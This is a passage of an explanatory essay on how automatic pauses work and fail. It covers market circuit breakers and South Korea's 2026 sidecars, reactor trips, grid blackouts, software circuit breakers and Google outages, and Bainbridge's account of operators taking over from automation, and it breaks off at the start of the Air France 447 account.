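Chen argues that regulators should also set the first threshold according to how volatile a market normally is. If prices move at random with a daily volatility of 3 percent, the market will be down 5 percent at some point on about one day in ten. If volatility is 1.5 percent, this will happen on fewer than one day in a thousand. A threshold that suits a calm market can be far too tight for a turbulent one. Past prices may be a poor guide to where to set the threshold, according to the 2017 draft by Chen and colleagues, because a new halt rule makes large falls more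 likely.

The cost of wide thresholds is that the pause comes late or, as in the flash crash of May 2010, not at all.

**Less predictable triggers.** Traders can't rush to trade before the price reaches a threshold if they don't know where it is. Subrahmanyam suggests letting officials call rare halts at their discretion. They could consider more than the price, and the uncertainty would weaken the magnet effect. But he accepts that investors may distrust a power that officials could use arbitrarily. Officials also take time to notice a problem and agree on what to do, so these halts lack the main advantage of automatic ones, which is speed. And if nobody knows when a halt will come, a rumour of one might start a rush to trade at any price level.

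Another option is to keep the trigger automatic but base it on something other than the fall in price. In the model from *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, a halt triggered by volatility had milder side effects than one triggered by price. Chen similarly recommends looking for direct signs that a market has stopped working, and he saw no obvious ones as the S&P 500 approached its threshold in March 2020. But it is hard to find a sign that appears early enough. For most of the afternoon of the flash crash, the number of S&P 500 futures orders close to the current price held steady while the rest of the order book was emptying.

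If connected markets stop and restart together, sellers have fewer other places to trade, and arbitrageurs are less likely to find one half of a trade frozen. The trading firm Optiver judged in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that US exchanges coordinated their halts very well during regular hours in March 2020. Coordination is harder across borders, and it does not cover private venues unless regulators include them.

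Halting related markets together reduces spillover between them during a halt, but it may strengthen the rush to trade beforehand, known as the magnet effect. Traders have more reason to sell before a halt in shares if they won't be able to sell futures during it. Short halts with a guaranteed reopening ease this conflict but give people less time to decide.

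## Does it help to stop only the automated traders?

People rush to sell before a halt because they fear being unable to sell during it. An exchange could let them keep trading by suspending only computer-driven orders, but there is little evidence that this calms a falling market. The New York Stock Exchange introduced two such rules in 1988 and abolished one of them in 1999. South Korea still has such a rule, and in 2026 it took effect dozens of times while prices kept swinging. Most of those swings followed news, so any kind of pause would have had difficulty preventing them.

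### New York's Rule 80A

Both New York rules belonged to Rule 80A and applied to DOT, the automated order system that had jammed in October 1987. The exchange proposed the first, the collar, in February 1988. It barred index arbitrageurs from trading through DOT once the Dow had moved 50 points up or down from the previous close. In October 1988 the exchange added the sidecar, which made program trades sent through DOT wait five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell 12 points. Program trading is the buying or selling of many shares at once by computer according to preset rules.

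The rules were introduced because arbitrageurs had spread selling from Chicago to New York during the crash. But blocking arbitrage also takes buyers away from futures, as the exchange's restrictions on DOT did on 20 October 1987. The Chicago Fed article confirms that the restrictions made arbitrage costlier and riskier and widened the gap between the two markets.

Like the market-wide triggers, these came to represent smaller percentage moves over time. Fifty points was about 2.4 percent of the Dow in 1988 but only about 0.65 percent in October 1997. In 1997 the sidecar took effect 37 times and the collar around 310 times, more than once per trading day. The collar had taken effect only about 130 times from 1990 through 1995. The Chicago Fed article expressed doubt that payment or trading systems had been in danger that often, and noted that no other exchange had matching restrictions.

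American studies of Rule 80A found only modest benefits, according to *한국주식시장에서 사이드카의 역할과 재설계* (Park, Eom and Chang, 2007), a study of the Korean sidecar. One found that volatility fell on days when the rule took effect, but that study covered just 28 days. Another found a small reduction. The New York exchange's analysis of 27 and 28 October 1997 found that the rule did nothing in particular to steady the market.

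The exchange abolished the sidecar in February 1999 and relaxed the collar so that it applied only after the Dow had moved 2 percent. The new collar let arbitrageurs keep trading, but in a falling market they could sell a share only after its price had ticked up. The collar was still in force in 2007. The United States now relies on market-wide halts and limit up-limit down, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*.

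### South Korea's three layers

The Korea Exchange runs a main market, whose index is the KOSPI, and a secondary market called Kosdaq. The main market has three kinds of pause.

| Pause | Trigger | What stops | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sidecar | KOSPI 200 futures stay at least 5% above or below the previous close for one minute | Program orders in the direction of the move | 5 minutes |
| Volatility interruption | One share's price moves sharply within a short time | Continuous trading in that share, which switches to an auction | 2 minutes |
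| Circuit breaker | The KOSPI falls 8% below the previous close | All trading in the market's shares | 20 minutes |

Only the sidecar treats computers and people differently. When futures fall, the exchange suspends program orders to sell but still accepts program orders to buy. Individuals can still buy and sell, and the futures market stays open. The sidecar can take effect only once a day, and never in the first five or last 40 minutes of trading, according to DigitalToday (2026).

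Kosdaq's version requires both a 6 percent move in futures and a 3 percent move in the share index. The additional condition makes a brief disturbance in futures alone less likely to set off a pause.

A sidecar therefore leaves people free to trade, but most of the market also keeps running while they decide. Park, Eom and Chang report that program trading made up less than 2 percent of the value traded on the main market in 1998 and about 8.5 percent in 2006. A sidecar does nothing to stop people and single-share algorithms from selling.

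### The first eight years

South Korea introduced the sidecar in November 1996, six months after it opened a market in index futures. Under the original rule, which was much tighter, a 3 percent move that lasted five minutes suspended program trading until futures came back to within 2 percent of the starting level. Park, Eom and Chang counted 269 of these suspensions between January 1997 and mid-July 1998, averaging 48 minutes each. Only 51 ended because futures had recovered. The rest lasted until the end of the day, the cut-off before the close or a wider halt.

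In July 1998 the exchange raised the threshold to 4 percent and fixed the length of the pause at five minutes, and in May 2001 it raised the threshold to 5 percent. The number of sidecars fell from 183 in 1998 to three in 2004. There were none from 2012 to 2019, according to DigitalToday. The newspapers' description of 2026 as a record year is therefore true only for the present threshold.

Park, Eom and Chang examined 275 of the sidecars from 1997 to 2004 minute by minute, comparing shares with program trading to shares without it. Prices did not bounce back after a sidecar, which they might have done if program selling had pushed them too low. Volatility was higher in the 20 minutes after a sidecar than in the 20 minutes before, even in the shares without program trading.

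Sidecars happen only on turbulent days, so this doesn't show that they cause volatility. To allow for that, the researchers built a sample of "pseudo sidecars". They concluded that one-sided waves of orders explained part of the pattern, and that real sidecars affected index arbitrage but had little effect on other program trading. Suspending all program trading therefore seemed hard to justify.

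Their earlier work was more favourable to the original rule, finding that until July 1998 sidecars had reduced temporary price swings and imbalances between buyers and sellers. Afterwards this benefit largely faded, and sidecars seemed to slow the market's response to news. The pause had been cut from 48 minutes to five, which may be too short to have the same effect. But the currency crisis that began in late 1997 was also passing, so the rule change may not be the reason.

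### A test under heavy use

Lee reports that by 30 July 2026 the exchange had suspended program trading 43 times on the main market and 29 times on Kosdaq. The main market had 26 of these suspensions, called sidecars, in 2008, during the global financial crisis, and three in 2025. By 23 September the totals had reached 49 and 32 (Im, 2026, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*).

Single shares paused even more often. Prokerala's *KOSPI volatility interruptions hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) reports 29,357 two-minute auctions on the main market in the first half of the year, or roughly 240 per trading day. The previous half-year record was 24,401, in early 2020. Many pauses probably happened while prices were rising, since the KOSPI climbed from about 5,000 in January to more than 9,000 in June.

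Press counts of the market-wide halts disagree. Financial News' *Seven of 13 Circuit Breakers Hit This Year* (2026) describes the halt on 13 July as the seventh of the year and the thirteenth since the rule began in 2000. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) also calls the halt on 28 July the seventh, and a separate report in the same newspaper calls the next day's halt the eighth. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) describes the halt on 6 November as the tenth, which fits the Financial News count if the two late-July halts were the eighth and ninth.

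The 6 November halt began at 9:03 a.m., three minutes after the opening. The sidecar rule excludes the first five minutes, so no sidecar could have come before the halt. The market therefore had no milder measure available while prices were adjusting to overnight news all at once.

Sidecars continued through November. On 23 November, the exchange suspended program selling for the second session in a row, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). At 9:06 the next morning, it suspended program buying as the index rose more than 5 percent on news of a leadership change at the chipmaker Nvidia, according to The Korea Times' *KRX activates buy-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp rise* (2026).

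### The Korean debate

Critics point out that on both 28 and 29 July, the market kept falling after a sidecar suspended program selling, and the 20-minute halt followed. They told Lee that five minutes is too short to change anyone's view of the market, and that orders pile up during the suspension and flood in afterwards. They also expect traders to rush their orders in as the threshold approaches, which is the magnet effect.

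Another complaint is that sidecars have become routine. Seo Ji-yong, a business professor at Sangmyung University, warned in a September column for the news site Newsway that investors may start to ignore a signal that comes every other day. His figure of 77 sidecars combines two markets that often pause on the same day. The main market alone had a sidecar on roughly one trading day in four up to late September, still far too often for an emergency measure. Park Kyung-bo, a Newsway journalist, argued in August that the country should discuss abolishing the sidecar.

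The exchange replied that the sidecar exists to keep sudden shocks from passing between futures and shares, and that it would improve the rule if necessary but saw no reason to abolish it immediately (Park Kyung-bo, 2026, *올해만 68번 울렸다*). Shin Se-don, an economist quoted by Lee, thought the falls were an inevitable correction after prices had risen too far. If he was right, a five-minute pause would not be expected to prevent them.

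The critics' evidence is weaker than it seems, because most sidecars did not lead to a full halt. By 30 July there had been 43 sidecars on the main market but only eight or nine full halts. Some of the 43 followed rises, after which no full halt is possible, so the proportion of sidecars that led to a halt must be higher for falls alone. But these figures do not show that sidecars work, because many 5 percent falls would stop short of 8 percent without any intervention.

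To test the exchange's defence, researchers would need to find out whether shares followed futures less violently because of the sidecar. They could compare times when a sidecar took effect with times when futures crossed 5 percent but the rule did not allow one, such as the last 40 minutes of the day or a second crossing on the same day. The comparison would be imperfect, because trading near the close differs from trading at noon, but it would be more informative than counting how often the market kept falling.

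The causes of the 2026 falls matter too. Park, Eom and Chang point out that a sidecar may help against a temporary disturbance in futures but only delays a fall that reflects real news, and Im notes that the sidecar's trigger cannot distinguish between the two. Reporters attributed the July halts to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran and to doubts about technology companies' spending on AI. They linked the November halt to fears that the US midterm elections would slow the construction of AI data centres.

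### Leveraged funds

Automated trading probably made the falls worse, though some of that trading came from products sold to ordinary investors. In late May, funds that multiply the daily gains and losses of a single company's shares began trading in Seoul. Financial News reports that five of the year's first seven market-wide halts came after these funds began trading. An analyst it quotes thought company earnings and downgrades by foreign banks started the July decline, but that these funds, derivatives and foreign investors' basket trades amplified it.

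A fund that promises twice a share's daily return has to sell when the share falls. Suppose it has 100 million won of investors' money and uses borrowing or derivatives to hold a position of 200 million. If the share drops 10 percent, the fund loses 20 million, leaving it with 80 million of investors' money and a position of 180 million. The position should now be twice 80 million, or 160 million, so the fund must sell 20 million won's worth, whatever its managers think of the company. Portfolio insurance forced the same kind of selling in 1987.

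The regulator responded mainly by restricting these products. From 31 July, investors needed a cash deposit of at least 30 million won. Daily trading value fell from 12.4 trillion won on 30 July to 0.7 trillion on 11 August, according to the Financial Services Commission's *Strengthened Investor Protection Measures to Take Effect from August 19* (2026). New investors also had to take a three-hour course and practise in a simulated market for at least five days.

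The main market then had no sidecars in the first three weeks of September. That is encouraging, but the market may have calmed down for other reasons, and the November halt shows that the restrictions did not prevent large falls. Still, they dealt with a source of forced selling before a crisis, when investors had days to learn about the product rather than five minutes to react.

### Who counts as automated?

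A selective pause works only if the exchange can tell which orders to stop. The Korean sidecar applies to program trading, not to computer trading as such. Park, Eom and Chang describe program trading as index arbitrage and the trading of whole baskets of shares, usually 15 or more at once. The sidecar may therefore delay a fund manager who personally decides to sell 20 companies' shares in one order, but let through an algorithm that trades only Samsung Electronics thousands of times a day.

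In the 1990s the size of the basket was a reasonable guide to whether a trade was automated, because few people could trade dozens of shares at once without a computer program. It is a much poorer guide now that algorithms handle orders of every size. The human decision may also come long before the automated trade. Someone who buys a leveraged fund in the morning has in effect agreed to the sales a computer makes for the fund that afternoon. A broker may sell a customer's shares to meet a margin call after the customer has ignored several messages. If an AI agent sells shares through its owner's ordinary brokerage account, the exchange may be unable to distinguish the order from one the owner typed.

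Exchanges could require brokers to label orders by how they were made, but traders would then have a reason to disguise automated orders as human ones, and many orders involve both a person and an algorithm. A limit on how many orders an account may send per second would be easier to enforce. It would slow the fastest traders without requiring anyone to establish how each order was made, though it would do little about a few very large sales.

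Hong Kong restricts all traders, so no one has to classify orders as human or automated. If an order would move a major share too far from its price five minutes earlier, trading continues for five minutes within a fixed price band. But the band doesn't give people the head start that a sidecar does, because if orders queue at the edge of the band, the computers' orders will usually be at the front.

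## How do power stations, electricity grids and computer services pause themselves?

Power stations, electricity grids and computer services pause themselves by shutting down or disconnecting any part whose readings cross a limit. This is often harder to do safely than halting a market. Traders' orders can be held while an exchange is stopped, but a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and when a power line disconnects, its load shifts to other lines. Engineers must therefore design the safe state of a stopped system as carefully as the trigger that stops it.

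A reactor has a safe state as long as its cooling works. An electricity grid as a whole has no safe state, because shutting it down causes the blackout that operators are trying to prevent. The best they can do is cut off some customers to keep power on for the rest. Designers of computer services have more choice, since they can often keep a limited version running while one part is down.

### Reactor trips

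A trip is the automatic shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Instruments track quantities such as the reactor's power and the temperature and pressure of its coolant. If one of these crosses its limit, control rods enter the core and absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction, stopping it within seconds.

A single sensor could miss a real emergency or shut down a healthy reactor. Plants therefore install several sensors for each quantity and shut down the reactor when a set number of them detect an emergency, which engineers call voting. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of missing an emergency and a 1 percent chance of raising a false alarm, and the sensors fail independently.

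| Arrangement | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either one can cause a trip | 0.01% | About 2% |
| Two sensors, both must agree | About 2% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | About 0.03% | About 0.03% |

Using three sensors makes both kinds of error rarer. Many reactors use four and require two to agree, so technicians can test one while the other three keep working.

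The calculation fails if one fault affects all the sensors. Google Cloud (2026) described such a fault in the backup power system of a data centre that serves its London region. On 20 October 2026, an underground cable fault cut the only mains feed in use. Technicians had disconnected a second feed for repairs, but it was still live up to the disconnection point. The main and standby controllers ran the same program and read the same sensors, which were on the live part of the second feed. Both controllers therefore detected a healthy supply, and neither started the generators. The batteries ran out about seven minutes after the cable fault.

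Reactor designers also have to decide what happens if the trip system itself loses power. In a typical pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power failure releases them and they fall in. A fail-safe system like this needs a continuous signal to keep running, so a cut wire or a dead controller stops it. Google's generators, by contrast, needed a command to start, so they stayed off when no command came.

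Railways applied the same principle to people. Perez quotes an 1898 London rule book on the small explosive charges that crews placed on the track to warn the next train. A driver who set one off had to stop and then treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

### Heat after the trip

A trip stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the core keeps giving off heat as it decays. This decay heat is roughly 6 percent of full power just after the trip, a little over 1 percent an hour later and about half a percent after a day. In a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, half a percent is 15 megawatts, enough to boil away about 6 litres of water every second.

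The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically, as intended, when an earthquake struck in March 2011. They still needed cooling to stay safe, but about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded the generators that powered it, and all three cores melted over the following days.

Many designers follow a rule that a plant must stay safe for a set period after a trip, often 30 minutes, even if its operators do nothing. This gives them time to work out what has happened before they act. In the time condition, the rule sets a minimum for the time that people need (U) and requires the automatic systems to keep the plant safe for that long. Westinghouse designed a newer reactor, the AP1000, to cool itself for 72 hours without operators or mains power, largely by letting water flow down from tanks above the core. That is long enough to bring in experts and equipment from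 elsewhere.

A safe state that needs a supply of energy can fail even in much simpler machines. Perez recounts how a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic in July 2013. The engineer had parked it on a slope for the night, held by hand brakes and air brakes. After a fire in the lead locomotive, firefighters shut the engine down, following railway instructions. With no engine running, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and there were too few hand brakes to hold the train. The derailment and fire killed 47 people. Canadian regulators responded with rules on securing stopped trains.

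### Shutting down a chemical plant

A chemical plant may have to stop in a particular order. For example, if two chemicals are reacting in a tank and giving off heat, cutting all the power would stop the supply of new chemicals, but it would also stop the cooling pump and the stirrer while the chemicals already in the tank kept reacting. It is safer to close the supply valves, keep cooling and stirring until the reaction dies down, release the remaining pressure and only then cut the power.

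The right response to a power failure differs from part to part. One spring might close a fuel valve while another opens a valve that supplies cooling water. Standards for industrial machinery similarly distinguish between a stop that removes power at once and one that first slows the machine under control. US law also allows for a controlled shutdown. If a court halts a workplace because of an imminent danger, the people needed to shut it down in a "safe and orderly manner" may stay.

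Perez describes automatic shutdown as one of several layers of protection in a plant. First, an operator responds to an alarm. If that fails, sensors and shutdown valves bring the plant to its safe state. If the shutdown fails too, relief valves and physical containment limit the damage.

The operator can be a weak layer of protection. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms went off for high pressure, but staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensed water. The real cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

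Attackers can also target the automatic layer, because it runs on software. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. It was built to reprogram the controllers that bring the plant to a safe state. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. The fail-safe design stopped the plant when tampering disrupted the controllers. But an attacker who made no mistakes could have left the plant running without protection, with no shutdown to reveal the change.

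### How grid relays spread a failure

A nuclear reactor that shuts down automatically to protect itself may take 1,000 megawatts away from a grid that is already in trouble. In the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, reactors at ten nuclear plants shut down, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Disconnecting is the safe state for each grid component, but the grid fails if too many components disconnect at once.

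Relays measure the current and voltage on a power line or generator and disconnect it when they detect a likely fault. This prevents damage that could take months to repair. But when a line is disconnected, the electricity it was carrying immediately takes other routes. If four lines each carry 75 percent of their limit and one disconnects, the other three each carry 100 percent. If one more disconnects, the last two each carry 150 percent.

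The 2003 blackout began in Ohio, where overgrown trees touched several power lines while the local utility's computers were failing. The trouble stayed local for about an hour. Then, at 4:05:57 p.m., a major line called Sammis-Star disconnected although it had no fault.

A backup relay disconnected an important power line after it misread heavy use as a distant short circuit. These relays divide the voltage on a line by its current, and a low result normally means a short circuit further along. But if the current doubles and the voltage drops to 80 percent of normal, the result falls to 40 percent of its usual value without any short circuit. In the next five minutes, another 13 important lines disconnected in the same way. The rest of the collapse took less than three minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

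These relays all operated as set, but the task force concluded that they widened the blackout and greatly sped it up. Without the relays, an overloaded line might have lasted another 20 to 30 minutes before it sagged into something. One line carried 160 to 180 percent of its normal limit for 20 minutes. The task force thought that as little as 15 minutes might have let operators recognise the problem and disconnect some customers in Ohio. Each automatic stop made the rest of the grid less stable, so the stops shortened the time before the harm was final (H), which they are supposed to lengthen.

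Relays need to act quickly in some situations. Once huge surges of power were crossing several states, relays quickly disconnected long lines in Pennsylvania and separated the failing area from the rest of the eastern grid, which stayed on. Relays also protected many generators from damage, so they were ready for the restart. The backup relays in Ohio and Michigan did harm because they reacted within seconds to overloads that the lines could have carried for much longer.

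### Load shedding

Load shedding deliberately disconnects some customers so that the rest can keep their power. It pauses service in steps, each cutting off only as many customers as designers expect will be necessary.

Electricity generation and demand have to match at every moment. In North America, the grid's alternating current normally runs at 60 hertz (cycles per second). If demand exceeds generation, the frequency falls. Relays anywhere on the grid can measure that fall and use it as a trigger, without a message from a control room.

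At the time of the blackout, the first customers typically lost power when the grid's frequency fell to 59.3 hertz, and more lost it as the frequency fell further. Each region had to be able to disconnect at least 25 to 30 percent of its demand in this way. The last customers lost power just above 57.5 hertz, the level at which generators disconnect to avoid damage.

A region that has broken away from the rest of the grid might have demand of 10,000 megawatts but only 8,000 megawatts of generation. When the frequency falls to 59.3 hertz, relays disconnect customers using 1,000 megawatts. Demand still exceeds generation, so the frequency keeps falling until it triggers the next step, which disconnects another 1,000 megawatts. Generation and demand now match, and 80 percent of customers still have power.

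In August 2003, automatic load shedding disconnected more than 10,600 megawatts of customers in New York and 7,800 in Ontario, but most of New York and Ontario still lost power. Violent swings in power would have made it hard to keep supply and demand balanced. Many generators also disconnected too early. If a generator disconnects at 59.4 hertz, before the first customers are disconnected at 59.3, it worsens the shortage and offsets the next round of load shedding. The task force found that many plants' settings did not fit the region's load-shedding plan, and that some settings protected equipment from conditions that did not threaten it.

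A different kind of load shedding, triggered by low voltage, might have prevented the whole blackout. The task force estimated that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed might have been enough. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts that customers eventually lost. However, the area had no system to disconnect customers automatically when voltage fell.

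### The Iberian blackout of 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power even though load shedding worked as planned. The blackout began with voltage that was too high, but load shedding was designed for a shortage of generation.

Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which flows back and forth in alternating-current equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that morning. When the voltage rose too far, some of them disconnected to protect their equipment. The grid lost the absorption they had provided, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

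The times below come from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation by investigators for ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts disconnect across five provinces |
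| 12:33:19 | The frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses came to about 2,000 megawatts, or roughly 8 percent of Spain's demand, which the trade publication Digital Substation gives as 25,638 megawatts. A grid can often survive a loss of that size if the only problem is a shortage. But disconnecting customers does not lower the voltage, and may even raise it, because lightly loaded lines tend to have higher voltages.

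Spain had devices that could have absorbed more reactive power, but staff had to connect them by hand. Staff had disconnected some that morning, when the voltage was swinging and was sometimes too low. At 12:32 only about 58 percent of their total capacity was connected, and there wasn't time to connect the rest. The grid went from its first big loss of generation to isolation in 24 seconds, so only automatic equipment could have responded in time.

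Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt lines to reach 435 kilovolts, close to the level at which plants disconnect, while Portugal allowed only 420. The investigators found that many plants' protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid.

The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that its defence systems activated as planned during the April 2025 blackout but could not have contained an incident of this kind. The operator had an interest in showing that its equipment worked, but the expert panel, led by specialists from two unaffected grid operators, agreed. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes the event as the first of its kind and attributes it to many interacting causes. The panel recommended that defence plans also cover fast changes in voltage.

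Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Digital Substation. Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators begin with power from a neighbouring country or from the few stations that can start on their own. They then reconnect customers in blocks small enough for the available generation to supply. Red Eléctrica called the connection with France crucial to the recovery.

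### Software circuit breakers

A software circuit breaker is code that stops one program from calling another that keeps failing. It prevents a fault in one service from spreading to everything that depends on it, and gives the failing service time to recover. It has three states.

| State | What happens to calls | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | All calls go through | Half of the last 20 calls fail, and the breaker opens |
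| Open | All calls fail at once without reaching the service | 30 seconds pass, and the breaker becomes half-open |
| Half-open | One trial call goes through | Success closes the breaker, and failure opens it for another 30 seconds |

The names follow electrical usage, in which a closed circuit carries current and an open one doesn't.

Suppose an online shop sends 50 requests a second to a payment service and can have at most 200 requests waiting at once. Each request normally takes a tenth of a second, so only about five are waiting at any time. If the payment service freezes, and the shop has no circuit breaker and waits 10 seconds for each answer, it reaches its limit of 200 after four seconds. The whole shop then stops, including pages that have nothing to do with payments.

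With a breaker, the shop might count a request as failed after two seconds. The first failures arrive two seconds after the freeze, and the tenth about 0.2 seconds later. Half of the last 20 calls have now failed, so the breaker opens. By then about 100 requests are waiting, which the shop can handle. The detection time (D) matters as much here as it does in a market. If the shop had kept the 10-second wait, no call would have counted as failed until well after the shop had stopped, and the breaker would have opened too late.

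While the breaker is open, the shop can still show its products, and it might accept orders and charge for them later. During the first 30 seconds, the payment service receives 1,500 fewer requests. If the service recovers 45 seconds after the breaker opens, the trial call at 30 seconds fails and a second one, about half a minute later, succeeds. The pause then lasts about 17 seconds longer than necessary, which is a minor drawback compared with flooding a broken service with requests.

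The breaker doesn't hand control to anyone, and 30 seconds is too short for an engineer to diagnose much. But it trips again after each failed test for as long as the fault lasts, so an engineer can take two hours if the shop can manage without payments for that long. Some of the auctions that restart trading after a US halt work a little like the half-open state, since the software keeps trying until it finds an acceptable price.

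### The restart problem

One successful trial call doesn't show that a service can handle 50 requests a second. If all the waiting customers return at once, they may overload it again. Google ran into this problem on 12 June 2025, when an outage hit its cloud services around the world. Its incident report, which a customer reprinted in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes how an off switch worked but the restart went badly.

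The fault was in Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud has permission and is within the customer's limits. Two weeks before the crash, engineers had added a feature with a "red-button" that could turn it off. They introduced the feature one region at a time, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with blank fields spread worldwide within seconds. Service Control tried to process the blank fields and crashed everywhere.

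Engineers were working on the problem within 2 minutes and had identified the cause within 10. The off switch was ready after about 25 minutes and in place in every region after 40. The stop therefore took about 30 minutes to apply (S), much longer than people took to notice and understand the problem. This delay makes the off switch a weak defence against an error that spreads in seconds.

Smaller regions soon recovered. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded their shared database. Engineers limited how quickly the copies restarted and sent some of the traffic elsewhere. In the worst-affected region, this took up to another 2 hours and 40 minutes, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*.

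Google said that Service Control lacked "randomized exponential backoff", a standard way to spread out a restart. With this method, a program that fails to connect waits a random time before trying again, and the maximum wait doubles after each failure. If 10,000 programs all try at once to reach a database that can serve 1,000 requests a second, they overload it. If each picks a random moment in the next 16 seconds, about 625 requests arrive each second, which the database can handle. The wait must be random because programs that all waited exactly 16 seconds would return together.

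The London outage in October 2026 began like a grid failure. When one zone lost power, its work moved automatically to neighbouring zones and overloaded them. Power had returned to the data halls by 8:20 a.m., but engineers held back services that might have interfered with storage devices still recovering from the power loss. They began gradually readmitting traffic at 11:45. The delay lengthened the outage for some customers but was meant to protect their data.

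Google also promised to make Service Control "fail open", so that requests can still go through if a check stops working. (An open circuit breaker does the opposite and blocks requests.) Failing open is sensible for a check on how much of a service a customer has used, since the worst result is some excess use, but it would be dangerous for a check on whether someone may read another person's files.

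In February 2026, a configuration error disabled part of the safety filter for Google's Gemini AI models, and customers received error messages for nearly two hours, according to Google Cloud. Whether a system should block or allow requests when a check fails depends on what the check protects. In this case, blocking requests interrupted service, but letting them bypass the filter could have been worse.

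### What makes a pause safe

| System | Safe state | What must keep working | What should come before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | No chain reaction, and a core covered with water | Cooling, and power for it if it needs any | Staff find out why the reactor tripped |
| Chemical plant | No reaction, with pressure and temperature under control | Cooling, stirring and pressure relief until the reaction has ended | Staff correct the fault and check each part in order |
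| Electricity grid | None for the whole grid, but some customers can go without power for a while | The balance of generation and demand, and control of voltage | Operators confirm that enough generation is available for each block of customers |
| Computer service | A limited service, or a refusal of risky requests | Stored data, and a way to tell customers and staff what is happening | A trial succeeds, and traffic then returns gradually |

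Finally, people can't use a pause in a computer service to make decisions if the stop also cuts off their information. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice of the June 2025 outage because its status page had gone down as well. Some customers could not tell what had failed because their own monitoring also ran on Google's cloud.

People have very different amounts of time to respond after these systems pause. A reactor with working cooling can stay shut down for weeks while staff investigate. When a grid disconnects some customers, the harm to them begins immediately and grows by the hour, so operators have to restore power before anyone fully understands the cause. The investigation into the Iberian blackout, for example, took almost 11 months.

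After a cable fault, staff at Google's London data centre had about seven minutes of battery power to find another supply. They tried to switch remotely, but the controller blocked the attempt because it still registered a healthy feed. They then switched by hand, and power returned about an hour after the fault. Google has since rewritten the emergency procedure so that the manual steps fit within the batteries' running time, and staff there practise it twice a shift.

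## What happens when a machine hands control to someone who is not ready?

People who take control before they are ready may misread the situation and make it worse, or may respond too late. A pause can stop a system as designed and still fail at the handover, when control passes to a person. Under the time condition, the handover fails when people need longer to understand and decide (U) than the pause allows. Automation tends to lengthen U, because people who rarely run a system get out of practice and lose track of what it is doing.

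### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of this problem is *Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) about factories, power stations and aircraft. It starts with designers who see human operators as unreliable and so automate as much as they can. The operators are left with whatever was too hard to automate, and their job is now to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

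Taking over requires manual control skills, which fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. After years of only monitoring the process, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. It is then hard to tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or a clumsy correction.

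Knowledge fades too, since people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned by running them by hand, and that the next generation would never get that chance.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing now. People who run a process by hand build up a mental picture of it from their recent decisions and predictions. Some operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to form it. An operator who has to respond quickly to an alarm must act on very little information.

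Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for rare events beyond about half an hour, so watching more closely does not ensure that operators are ready to take control. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

When the machine fails, something unusual is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than normal but has had less practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators learn the least from daily work.

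The paper does not measure how much automation weakens operators' performance, or compare that loss with the failures automation prevents. A plant may be safer overall even if its staff handle the remaining emergencies badly, but its designers can't count on them to rescue it at short notice.

Bainbridge advised shutting a system down automatically if that is simple and inexpensive. People can handle a failure if they can safely take several minutes to work out what is happening. A failure that takes only seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the process. Aircraft are a particularly hard case because they can't stop in mid-air.

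### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, their readings stopped agreeing, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds later, killing everyone on board. This account comes from the official French investigation, BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

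The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes before the autopilot disconnected, so two copilots were in charge.

| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The copilot in the right-hand seat takes the controls and soon raises the nose |
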